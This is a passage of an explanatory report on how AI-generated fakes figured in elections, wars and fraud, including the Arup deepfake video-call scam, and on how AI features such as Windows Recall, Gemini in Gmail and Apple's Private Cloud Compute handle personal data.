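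The other 66 had little or no such potential. In 24 cases, evidence showed that too few people believed the claim for it to have the feared effect. In 19, the subject was inconsequential, and in 17, the claim was only narrowly inaccurate. Political content was the most common kind, appearing in 71 of the 112 items. Much of it showed prominent politicians announcing policies that did not exist.

The 41% is a judgment about potential harm, not a measure of actual harm. It probably overstates the danger of the average AI fake, since Full Fact looks for claims worth checking and ignores a lot of harmless material. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also included any article that raised the possibility of AI involvement, but Full Fact was certain of it in only 33 cases and almost certain in another 13.

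### Whether the falsehood needed AI

A count of AI fakes overstates what AI has caused if the same falsehoods would have spread without it. EDMO listed the four false stories that circulated most widely in the EU in January 2026. Three of them, about Venezuelans celebrating the capture of President Maduro, protests against immigration agents in the United States, and protests in Iran, used both AI-generated and miscaptioned material. For example, some people generated scenes of Iranian protesters, while others passed off videos of incidents in Greece as footage from Iran. Without AI generators, all three stories would probably still have spread, though with fewer or less dramatic pictures.

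AI matters more when there is no genuine footage to reuse. In February 2026, fabricated images showed Volodymyr Zelensky and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to EDMO. Making such images with photo editing would have taken more skill and time. AI image generators made it easy to produce local versions for different countries, including Ireland and Slovakia.

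Health misinformation falls somewhere between these cases. It made up 57% of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube in the October 2025 sample. In one YouTube video with 61,700 views, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro", with a white coat and fake diplomas, told viewers that honey can raise testosterone. The most common misleading message in the whole sample was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases, which people were claiming long before video generators existed. But AI let this channel publish one video after another without the actor and set that inventing a doctor used to require. AI probably increased the number of such health videos, and perhaps made the advice more convincing.

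The channel also earned advertising money, which helps explain why it made so many videos about honey. Science Feedback found advertisements on 81% of the eligible YouTube channels that had repeatedly misled viewers, compared with 90% of the reliable ones. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita uncovered a network of TikTok accounts that made money from AI-generated videos of protests, according to EDMO. Cheap generators let such accounts make more videos, but the audience and the income come from the platform, which is one reason distribution may matter more than supply. If the platforms stopped paying, many of these accounts would have little reason to continue.

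## Case reports from elections, wars and fraud

Case reports, unlike counts, describe what happened when particular fakes appeared in an election, war or fraud. Elections have received the most attention, partly because so many people had predicted trouble.

### What people expected of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk. More than two billion people in at least 50 countries were due to vote that year, and many experts predicted that the US presidential race would be the first "AI election", according to Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024).

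Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote the review of AI use in those elections that Simon and Altay rely on. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covers every entry in WIRED magazine's worldwide database. Despite the title, some entries are not deepfakes but other uses of AI, such as chatbots that gave voters wrong answers.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Candidates and their supporters mostly used AI to improve their own campaign material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

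For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars.

In the best-known deceptive case, a phone call used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call played a recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. The call could also work only on people who believed the president was phoning them in person.

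Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project's finding that misinformation about the US election used "cheap fakes", older methods such as slowing down or miscaptioning footage, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as AI-generated content.

The estimate of a few hundred dollars is for a single item. The saving hardly matters to a campaign that wants one fake, but a forger who wants 3,000 might pay $600,000 without AI (at $200 each) and only a few thousand dollars with it. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that demand for misinformation is limited, but their 78 cases can't test this because the database doesn't record who saw each item or what they believed.

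Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also reviewed the year's elections. According to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*, they found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated content had changed the result of any major election. They did find automated accounts posing as voters, false endorsements from public figures and several fakes that went viral, and they thought AI was damaging trust in information generally.

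The Abundance Institute's *Part V* reaches a more confident conclusion. After collecting about 42 weeks of data before the US vote, the institute found no evidence that generative AI had harmed the process or the outcome. The institute promotes new technologies, so it may not have looked very hard for harm. But the Turing researchers, who wanted stricter rules for social media platforms, couldn't point to a changed result either.

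As far as anyone can tell, the dramatic predictions for 2024 were therefore wrong. The reviews are much weaker evidence against modest effects, such as a fake misleading 50,000 people without changing an election's result.

### A false withdrawal in Ireland

A better fake appeared in October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election. The video imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, including a well-known newsreader, and showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was pulling out of the race. Connolly told voters that she was still running, and Meta removed the video from Facebook. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes.

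A Connolly supporter who believed the video would have had no reason to vote, even if their opinion of her had not changed. The evidence that campaign messages rarely change political preferences is therefore less reassuring here than it would be for a fake scandal.

The forger also imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, a broadcaster that people trust. Judging a video by its source protects viewers only if they can tell a real bulletin from a fake one.

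However, the video was easier to correct than most lies, because the candidate could deny it herself within hours and anyone who doubted it could check RTÉ's website. A fake recording of a private conversation would have been much harder to disprove before polling day.

Connolly won despite the fake, but some voters may still have stayed at home because of it. Polls had put her well ahead, and she beat her main opponent by more than 30 points, so the fake could have reduced her vote by several points without changing the result.

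### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, many makers of AI-generated political videos were political campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks U.S. political advertising, began counting AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads that year.

News reports give very different totals for the spending on these ads, mostly because they date from different points in the campaign:

| Date in 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending |
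|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million |
| November 12 | – | $187 million |

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gives the May spending figure. The group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) gives the May number of ads and the September figures. Its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives the October total, and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) adds the number of ads.

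The latest total is $187 million, which Deck (2026) reported after the election in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, crediting the journalism institute Poynter. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, gives a figure of "over $100 million". It was published after the $137 million figure, but it is a rough estimate for early October by one of the project's directors.

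Spending on such ads has grown enormously since the 2024 election cycle, when the project found less than $50,000 of it. But some of the growth during 2026 probably comes from a wider search. In May, the researchers looked for news reports of AI ads, disclaimers and deepfakes, and by September they were also looking for other AI-generated visuals.

The dollar figures cover the cost of showing the ads, not making them, and include the full amount for an ad with only one AI-generated scene. Even so, $187 million is less than 2% of the more than $10 billion that the media-tracking firm AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising, according to Dale Leal. The true share must be higher, because nobody can reliably identify every ad that used AI.

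In October, Republicans paid for 81% of the ads and Democrats for 12%. By November, Deck put the share from Republican-affiliated groups at 90%.

### What the ads showed, and how many disclosed AI

An ad that uses AI isn't necessarily deceptive. One of the most discussed, from the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton, showed his opponent James Talarico at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis to make God nonbinary. Dale Leal describes the voice and image as realistic but the scene as implausible, and by the end Talarico is using crayon to draw himself with a crown. Talarico's remarks in the ad were based on things he had said. After 20 seconds, a notice told viewers that AI had generated some of the video.

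Few viewers can have thought that Talarico really did this, but the ad could still mislead them about what he meant, because it took his remarks out of context and put them in a ridiculous setting. Campaigns have always quoted opponents selectively, but a generator lets them show an opponent appearing to say the words sincerely.

National Republicans used the same defence for another deepfake of Talarico. Their spokeswoman said Democrats were panicking at "James Talarico's own words" (The Express Tribune, 2026), while his campaign accused the other side of making deepfakes to mislead Texans. Such ads may also use up an opponent's time. PolitiFact reports a warning that candidates will have to answer false narratives instead of getting their own message across.

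A New York ad was more clearly deceptive. It showed Governor Kathy Hochul walking with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him, "don't say affordable." Neither the walk nor the remark happened, according to Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*. The ad carried no notice that it was AI-generated.

Greenwood reports that only 27% of the ads found by mid-October disclosed that they used AI. Just 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. In September, the 69% of ads without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending, so they cost more on average than the ads with one.

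Even 27% is probably too high, because the Wesleyan researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers, so they were more likely to miss an undisclosed ad than a disclosed one. But a missing disclaimer matters much more in the Hochul ad than in one that used AI to draw a cartoon background, and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

A disclaimer might not prevent the damage either. In the experiments with fake videos of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, viewers thought less of the politicians even though they found the videos hard to believe.

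### Why an election result can't measure the effect

A month before the midterms, The Fulcrum ran the headline *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), a warning much like those of 2024. After the vote, NPR reported that the AI ads had not swayed voters.

NPR's conclusion is plausible. The AI ads were a small part of a huge volume of advertising, and the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite found that ordinary political ads hardly change votes. But measuring the effect of the AI ads would require knowing how the same people would have voted without them, which nobody can observe because each election happens only once.

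An election's result is poor evidence of whether a fake changed votes. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote, and his party lost. In Ireland, Connolly faced a fake at the same stage of the campaign and won. Without the fakes, Šimečka might still have lost and Connolly might have won by more.

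Comparing places where an ad ran with places where it did not is only a little better. Campaigns spend money where they expect a close race, so those places differ from the others before anyone sees the ad. Opinion polls can show a change over time, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, which is too large to detect a fake that moved half a percent of voters. A shift of that size could still decide a very close election.

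The best available way to test whether AI ads sway voters is to create a comparison group. A campaign could randomly choose which districts see an AI ad and which see an ordinary one, then compare the votes. Without a comparison like this, "the ads did not sway voters" can mean only that nobody noticed an effect.

Researchers outside the campaigns struggle even to get data. A team at New York University built an archive of AI-generated political content and asked for contributions, but Brookings reports that very few political consultants sent any, perhaps because voters dislike AI ads. Researchers have also lost access to large-scale data on what social media users see, and the platforms' own archives of political ads have gaps.

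Confident claims that AI-generated media did or did not affect elections are therefore suspect. But showing that it misinformed people does not require showing that it changed votes. An ad that attributes invented words to Hochul misinforms everyone who believes it.

### Genuine footage that people doubted

Wars create great demand for pictures from places journalists can't easily reach. During the 2026 war between Israel, the United States and Iran, AI-generated footage added to the usual supply of old and miscaptioned clips.

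Governments and their supporters make some of this material. In autumn 2025, the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital threats, identified an Israeli-backed operation that used AI-generated videos to try to stir up a revolt in Iran. The White House has released AI-generated videos and memes in the style of computer games, some promoting the war with Iran, according to The Express Tribune. These game-style memes are propaganda, but hardly anyone will mistake them for real footage.

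In March 2026, during the war, rumours spread on social media that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. He posted a real video to show that he was alive, but some people dismissed it as AI-generated. The Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) quotes its researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying the episode "shows that the risk cuts both ways".

This is close to what Rini predicted. Ten years earlier, a new video of a politician talking would have ended most rumours of his death. In 2026, a sceptic could reply that Netanyahu's office had the motive and the tools to fake one. The video was then about as much evidence that Netanyahu was alive as a written statement from the same office.

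It was not quite the unresolvable dispute Rini had in mind, though, because a living prime minister can meet foreign leaders, appear before reporters and take questions about that morning's news, and all of that would be very hard to fake for long. But the victims of an air strike may have no other proof to offer if people dismiss the only video of their bombed village.

Sometimes a politician gives people the excuse to doubt a video, though those who doubted Netanyahu's were not necessarily responding to a lie by anyone in power. In September 2025, reporters asked Donald Trump about a video of somebody throwing a bag out of an upstairs window at the White House. His press office had already told journalists that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but Trump said it was probably AI and argued that the windows were too heavy to open. He then said that if something really bad happened,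 he might just have to blame AI.

PolitiFact describes two earlier examples. Trump wrongly said a montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and later said the same of a picture of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event.

None of these denials was very convincing. Trump's own staff contradicted the one about the window, and thousands of people had been in the crowd. These cases show that a powerful politician will try the excuse and has thought about using it again, but not that it works. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, it mostly failed against video. A denial is more likely to succeed when only one recording exists and no independent witness can confirm what it shows.

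### Stolen faces in Canada

Several of these cases involve famous people, whose staff and supporters can answer a fake quickly. Researchers at McGill University found a network that copied much less prominent people. Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation*, reports that they identified at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes to spread divisive political content.

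The operators took footage of real influencers, added AI-generated voices and altered the picture so that the influencers seemed to be saying the new words. Some of them were Canadian, including Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old political commentator with hundreds of thousands of followers. "The words coming out of my mouth weren't my words," he said. He was posting about Alberta's referendum in October 2026 when followers began to send him the fakes.

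Over three months, about 3,000 of the network's videos drew more than 20 million views. That averages fewer than 7,000 views per video, so most probably had modest audiences. The total is still large for a campaign that cost its operators little, but one person who scrolled past 50 of the videos would account for 50 of those views. Some viewers presumably lived outside Canada, since the network also covered the US midterms.

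One of the main obstacles the sceptics describe is that viewers have little reason to trust an unknown account. The network got around this by using faces that some viewers already knew and trusted. Bennett's case also shows a weakness of this method, because his followers knew him well enough to suspect something was wrong and told him.

The researchers could not establish who ran the accounts. They concluded that the operators were outside North America, possibly in east or south Asia, and were willing to set Canadians against each other and against the United States. The operators' motive is unknown, but they may have wanted political influence or simply views, like the TikTok accounts that earned money from invented protests.

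No one measured whether the videos changed any opinions or votes. They harmed Bennett either way, because strangers used his face to make him appear to hold views he did not hold.

### A $25 million video call

Fraud is easier to investigate than political persuasion, because the victim knows how much money is missing and can usually say why they handed it over. One of the best-documented cases happened at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024. Hong Kong police and the company later described how the fraud worked:

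1. An employee in the finance department received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for help with a secret transaction.
2. The employee suspected a scam.
3. The fraudsters invited the employee to a video conference. The chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared on the screen, and they looked and sounded right. All of them were deepfakes, which the fraudsters had made from existing recordings.
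4. The fake colleagues asked the employee to introduce themselves, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly. Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance, so nobody on the screen could hold a real conversation.
5. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth HK$200 million in total (about $25 million).
6. About a week later, the employee checked with head office and discovered the fraud.

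The employee doubted the written message until the video call changed their mind. This is much better evidence that a deepfake caused harm than anything available from an election, although a persistent fraudster might still have succeeded with a phone call.

The fakes did not have to be very good. A single unexpected question might have exposed the fakes, but the fraudsters controlled the meeting and gave the employee little chance to ask one. They also used old tricks, demanding secrecy and posing as a senior executive to an employee used to following instructions. However realistic the video was, Arup could have stopped the transfers by requiring staff to call the executive back on a known number.

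But better generators remove some of the remaining obstacles. A fraudster who can animate a face during a live conversation doesn't have to cut the meeting short. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are generally sceptical about political deepfakes, accept that more sophisticated videos could make scams more convincing. Partly for this reason, they left the four scams in WIRED's database out of their argument about political misinformation.

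Official statistics suggest that AI plays a part in many frauds, but still a minority of those reported. The FBI's internet crime centre received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. That was roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to all crimes reported to the centre that year.

The $893 million covers any complaint in which AI seemed to be involved, not just those about deepfakes. It includes investment scams that may have used AI only to write messages or invent a website. The figure could also be much too low, because many victims never report a fraud, and someone who sent money after a call from a "grandson" may not know whether the voice was a clone or an actor.

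Impersonation scams already took large sums without AI. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which counts these scams whatever tools the fraudsters used. Some of the money now lost to deepfakes would therefore have gone to impostors anyway. The Arup case is a reason to think that not all of it would have, because the employee had seen through the older method.

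### Which cases become known

The number of known cases depends heavily on who collects them. WIRED listed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, started its list earlier, in September 2023, and reached 133. Neither total is a good measure of how many fakes there were.

People who collect cases miss some of the most successful fakes, because a video that nobody recognises as AI-generated never gets listed. They also miss most failures. A fake that 30 people saw does not make the news, and neither does a fraud that ended when the victim became suspicious and hung up. The known cases tend to involve a famous victim, a large loss or an unusual method.

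A single case can still prove that something is possible. Arup's loss showed that fraudsters will fill a video conference with fake colleagues, which a company could reasonably have doubted before 2024. The sequence of events also showed where a simple check would have helped. Other companies can't use the case to estimate how likely they are to receive such a call, because nobody knows how many fraudsters have tried the same thing and failed.

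## What AI features in everyday software collect, and where the data goes

The Arup fraud depended on deceiving somebody at the company, but an AI feature can expose private data without deceiving anyone, because it reads people's messages and documents in normal use. The risk depends on what happens to the data afterwards.

### The path of one email thread

Suppose a woman asks an AI feature to summarise a long email thread about her brother's illness. Her request can set off up to seven steps:

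1. The feature collects the text. It needs the whole thread, including what her relatives wrote, and it may open attachments too.
2. The text goes to a model, which runs either on her device or on a company's servers.
3. The model processes the text in readable form. Encryption protects the thread on its way to a server, but an ordinary server has to decrypt it first, so the company that runs the server could look at it.
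4. The company may keep the request, the summary or both.
5. Its staff or contractors may read some of what it keeps, usually to check the quality of the answers.
6. The company may train later models on it.
7. The feature may remember facts from the thread for future answers, or the company may use them to choose advertisements.

A company can carry out the first three steps without the others, so "the AI reads my email" is often true when "the AI trains on my email" is false.

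Where the data goes can also depend on which feature of a phone someone uses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, examined how AI features handle messages from encrypted apps such as WhatsApp. When someone dictated a WhatsApp message to Apple's assistant Siri, the text and the recipient's phone number went to Apple's servers, even though WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Apple says it does not store the transcript unless the user has agreed to help improve Siri. But when Apple Intelligence summarises incoming notifications, the model runs on the phone and the text stays there.

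On Android, users can let Google's Gemini assistant read their notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Signal. EFF found no documentation of what Google collects or stores when they do. When EFF asked, Google replied only that it "builds technical data protections" and uses data responsibly. EFF concluded that nothing technical stops Google from accessing the text. Google's vague answer is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it leaves users unable to check it.

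### Recall's first version and its redesign

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and recognises the text in it so that users can search for things they saw earlier, such as a web page from last week. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) says that the screenshots stay on the computer and that the company does not train AI on them.

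The first version of Microsoft's Recall stored the text it recognised in screenshots in a single database that malicious software on the computer could copy. Willison (2024) reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tried this with ordinary data-stealing software. Microsoft's security software detected the theft, but too late to prevent it. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that extracted the database. According to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, Recall had also captured credit card and social security numbers.

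Windows already encrypted the whole disk on these machines, but disk encryption mainly protects a computer that is switched off. Once the owner has signed in, programs can read the owner's files.

Microsoft responded in early June 2024 by making Recall opt-in. On June 13, five days before the planned launch, it limited the feature to volunteer testers. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) then described a new design that encrypts each snapshot and processes it in an isolated part of the computer's memory, which even an administrator can't read. Users have to confirm their identity, normally with their face or a fingerprint, before searching their snapshots. Microsoft also hired an outside security company, which it did not name, to test the design.

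The new version of Recall began reaching the public in April 2025. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* reports that Beaumont found security had improved, but he complained that nobody had published independent research on Recall in almost a year and that news articles were repeating Microsoft's assurances.

According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Hagenah found in 2026 that Recall's encryption was sound but that he could still obtain Recall's contents. Recall has to decrypt snapshots to show them to the user, and a program running under the user's account could collect them at that point. He reported this to Microsoft on March 6. Microsoft closed the case on April 3, saying that Recall's behavior matched its documented design.

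Microsoft has a reasonable point, since malware running under someone's account can already read many of their files and take its own screenshots. But those screenshots start on the day of infection. Recall may give the intruder a searchable record of the months before it, including pages and messages the user never saved.

Recall's filters make this record less sensitive, but it can still contain private information. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* says that filtering "helps reduce" the passwords and card numbers that Recall stores. Recall also skips private browsing windows and any websites the user has chosen to exclude, although parts of an excluded site can still appear in a snapshot, for instance in the browser's history.

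### People who write to a Recall user

Someone who sends a message to a Recall user has no say in whether Recall saves it. If the recipient opens the message on a computer running Recall, a snapshot may preserve it even after the sender deletes it or the app makes it disappear. People could already photograph a screen, but they had to choose to save a particular message, while Recall saves messages without anyone making that choice.

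Group chats make this more likely. Suppose that 2% of people use Recall on the computer where they read their messages (an invented figure). In a chat with 30 members, each member would have about a 44% chance that at least one of the other 29 was recording.

In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking all screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default to keep the app out of Recall. Microsoft had given app makers no setting for this, as jlund (2025) explained in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*. Signal used the technology that stops people from copying films on Netflix, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has simply given us no other option*. Signal admitted that the block makes the app less convenient. The protection works only while the recipient leaves it switched on, so the sender still depends on someone else's settings.

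In September 2026, The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* put the share of Windows 11 computers able to run Recall below 10%. The share of people who have turned it on must be lower, but it will probably grow as people replace old machines.

### Gemini in Gmail

Gmail's "smart features" setting lets Google use the content of emails to help people write replies or to suggest calendar events. Briceño (2025), reporting for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that this setting was on by default in the United States. Paying subscribers could get more features, including summaries by Gemini.

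Google says it doesn't use data from Workspace, the group of products that includes Gmail, to train the models behind Gemini and Search "without permission", according to California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool*. The promise covers only systems "outside of Workspace", so it does not rule out using mail to improve features within Gmail. It also does not technically prevent Google from using the data.

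Different rules apply if the user asks for the same summary in the separate Gemini app. When Briceño asked the app to summarise an email, it first requested permission to read the message. EFF found that, by default, Google stores people's activity in the Gemini app, lets human reviewers see it and uses it to train its products. If a user turns this history off, Google still keeps a copy for 72 hours. Google says nobody reviews or trains on those copies, but EFF found no technical limit that would prevent it. A summary can reveal as much as the email itself, so someone who wants to keep their mail out of training should check the settings in both places.

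Rumours about Gmail often blur these distinctions. One Instagram post, which had more than 146,000 likes by November 19, 2025, claimed that Google had just given its AI access to every email and attachment. Google's announcement that week was about Gemini Deep Research, which reads a person's mail only if they choose Gmail as a source. The post was wrong about the new tool, but the smart features setting did give Google's software broad access to mail by default.

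### The lawsuit over Gmail's default

Two Google users challenged that default in *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action filed in California in November 2025. They said that users previously had to turn on Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet, but that in October Google turned it on for everyone who had not opted out. They argued that this broke several laws, including a 1967 California law against wiretapping and recording confidential communications without consent.

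Google denied wrongdoing. In January 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the users had not alleged that anyone accessed their data or that they were harmed, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*.

Judge Noel Wise agreed on July 7. She noted that the two users had seen no sign of Gemini using their data, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). She gave them 21 days to file a revised complaint. The press does not seem to have reported one since.

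The court ruled only that the users had not shown a concrete injury, which federal courts require before they will hear a case, and did not decide whether Google's default was lawful. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, concludes that plaintiffs must describe what an AI tool did rather than what it could do. That is hard for anyone outside the company, since a system can process an email without leaving a trace the user can see.

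The judge also reasoned that the users could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. That is a fair answer to people with Gmail accounts, but it doesn't help someone who uses another email service and writes to a friend on Gmail, because only the friend can change the setting.

### Servers that the provider cannot look into

Apple and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, go further for some of their AI features and promise that they *cannot* see the data. When a request is too demanding for the phone, Apple Intelligence sends it to a system called Private Cloud Compute. WhatsApp uses a similar system, Private Processing, for features such as summaries of unread messages. It needs one because its chats are end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in a chat can read it. Sending messages to an ordinary AI server would break that protection.

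The two systems differ in detail but follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The company records a digital fingerprint of its server software in a public log, which nobody can secretly alter. Any change to the software, however small, produces a different fingerprint.
2. Before it sends any text, the phone asks the server to prove which software it is running. Security hardware in the server signs the answer.
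3. The phone compares the answer with the log and refuses to continue if they don't match.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the approved software can read it. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the user's internet address from the server.
5. The server produces the answer and deletes the request.

If Apple secretly changed its software to save every request, the software's fingerprint would change. Phones would not send anything to the altered servers unless Apple added the new fingerprint to the log, where outsiders could notice it.

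A matching fingerprint shows that the server is running the published software, but someone still has to check whether that software is safe. Apple publishes its server software for researchers, lets them run it on their own Macs and has offered up to a million dollars for reports of serious flaws. Users who don't inspect the software themselves can benefit if enough qualified people do.

The promise also depends on the hardware that signs the answers. Academic researchers have broken similar protections on other servers by attaching equipment to the memory, so someone with physical access to a data centre may be able to read data that the company says it cannot read. This would be much harder than looking up a file on an ordinary server, and the relay makes it difficult to target a particular person.

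The larger gap is that these systems protect only the requests that go through them. EFF pointed out that Siri had nothing like Private Cloud Compute for the requests it sent to Apple. In WhatsApp, Meta can't see a summary made with Private Processing, but it receives and can use questions typed to the Meta AI chatbot. Many users probably don't know that the two features handle their data differently.

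Private servers also don't give people control over when a message leaves their phone, and EFF argues that this loss of control erodes privacy. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting partly addresses this by letting one member of a chat stop the others from using the chat's messages for AI features.

### Joining data from several services

In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini combine information from services such as Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. In Google's example, a man at a tyre shop needed his car's tyre size and number plate. Gemini could work out the tyre size from the car's model and find the number plate in one of his photos.

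Google already had all of this information, but an assistant makes it easier to draw conclusions from it. A pharmacy receipt, a search for side effects and a photo of a hospital corridor may each reveal little, but an assistant that can read all three could infer a diagnosis. Anyone who gets into the account could then ask for that diagnosis instead of searching through ten years of mail.

In 2025, a reviewer named Circelli tested an earlier connection between Gemini and his Google data. California Insider reports that Gemini's responses described one of his character flaws and identified his first crush in elementary school. He complained that Google had neither explained the connection when he signed up nor let him opt out at the start.

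At launch, Personal Intelligence was off until the user chose which services to connect. Google said it does not train Gemini directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but does train it on limited information such as prompts and Gemini's answers. Those answers may contain facts from the inbox, so some of its contents may still be used in training.

### Training and advertising

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose which posts and advertisements they see. Someone who asks the chatbot about hiking may get advertisements for boots. Meta told Briceño that it designed the system to keep conversations about religion, sexual orientation and ethnic origin out of advertising. Users can opt out only by not talking to the chatbot.

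A post on X with 1.6 million views falsely claimed that the same policy would feed every private message into Meta's AI. Meta says it doesn't train its AI on private messages, but it does train on public posts and photos, which can include people who have never had an account. If a user names a friend in the caption of a public photo, Meta may use both the photo and the caption.

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, began training AI on some American members' profiles and public posts in November 2025. It excludes private messages, and members can opt out through a setting, but they have to know the setting exists. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at Berkeley, told Briceño that such settings are often difficult to find.

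### Default settings and how to change them

The table gives the most recent defaults documented for each feature. Companies can change them with an update.

| Feature | Default | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Off (July 2026) | Settings > Privacy & security > Recall & snapshots. "Turn Windows features on or off" removes it entirely. |
| AI in Gmail | On in the United States (November 2025) | Turn off smart features in Gmail's settings, including those for Workspace. |
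| History in the Gemini app | On (2025) | Tap the profile picture, then Gemini Apps Activity. |
| Apple Intelligence, including Private Cloud Compute | On for supported iPhones (since early 2025) | Settings > Apple Intelligence & Siri |
| WhatsApp summaries through Private Processing | Off (at launch, 2025) | Leave off, or turn on Advanced Chat Privacy in each chat. |
| Personal Intelligence | Off (at launch, January 2026) | Disconnect the services in the Gemini app's settings. |

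Some of these switches turn off more than a user may want. An iPhone user who objects to Apple Intelligence reading one app's notifications has little choice but to turn off the whole system, though parental controls can disable a few functions such as the writing tools. Turning off Gmail's smart features also removes older tools that have little to do with Gemini. EFF wants phones to offer a separate AI permission for each app, as they already do for location, and an "on-device only" mode like Samsung's.

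### What is new compared with older scanning

Email providers scanned mail automatically long before generative AI. Spam filters must examine incoming messages, and Gmail used to search them for keywords to choose advertisements. The keyword scanning led to a lawsuit under wiretapping laws, which a federal judge allowed to proceed in 2013, according to Robertson's *Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning*. In 2017, Google stopped using Gmail content to personalise advertisements.

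Google already stores the mail, so AI summaries add risk mostly through what the software can now do with it. A keyword scanner could match a message about back pain to a mattress advertisement, but it couldn't answer questions about the account owner's health or follow instructions hidden in an email, as an AI assistant can.

WhatsApp's Private Processing and Recall can add more risk than Gemini in Gmail. WhatsApp's operators could not read chats before Private Processing and are still not supposed to be able to, but the text of some chats now passes through their servers, so users have to trust a complicated system that they did not need before. Recall keeps its snapshots on the device, but they form a record that most computers never kept.

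### The companies' case for the benefits

Microsoft says that internal testers found Recall easier than looking through their browser history, and that some used it to review an online course or find a lost presentation. It also argues that AI runs faster on the user's own computer and can work there without an internet connection. Google argues that an assistant with access to a person's plans and purchases, as Personal Intelligence has, can give more useful answers than one that has to ask about them.

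These benefits are plausible, and finding old documents more quickly has an obvious appeal. But Microsoft's evidence consists of remarks from its own early testers, who may like new software more than most people do. Microsoft did not report how much time the testers saved.

Microsoft is testing a more limited alternative to Recall. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* describes Context Vault, an app that offers a similar search but takes no automatic screenshots. Users have to install it themselves and choose what to put in it. If users find it nearly as useful as Recall, it will be hard to justify taking screenshots every few seconds.

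## Security tests and recorded leaks

A company's documentation describes what it intends to do with people's data. To find out what data an outsider could get, researchers attack AI systems. A successful attack proves that a leak is possible, but not that any user's data has leaked. Most leaks that have affected users so far happened in much simpler ways than these attacks.

### Personal data that models memorise

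A language model learns by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text, and it sometimes memorizes a passage and can reproduce it exactly. If the passage contains a phone number, anyone who can use the model may be able to extract the number. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of research on such attacks, lists full names, addresses and phone numbers among the details models have revealed.

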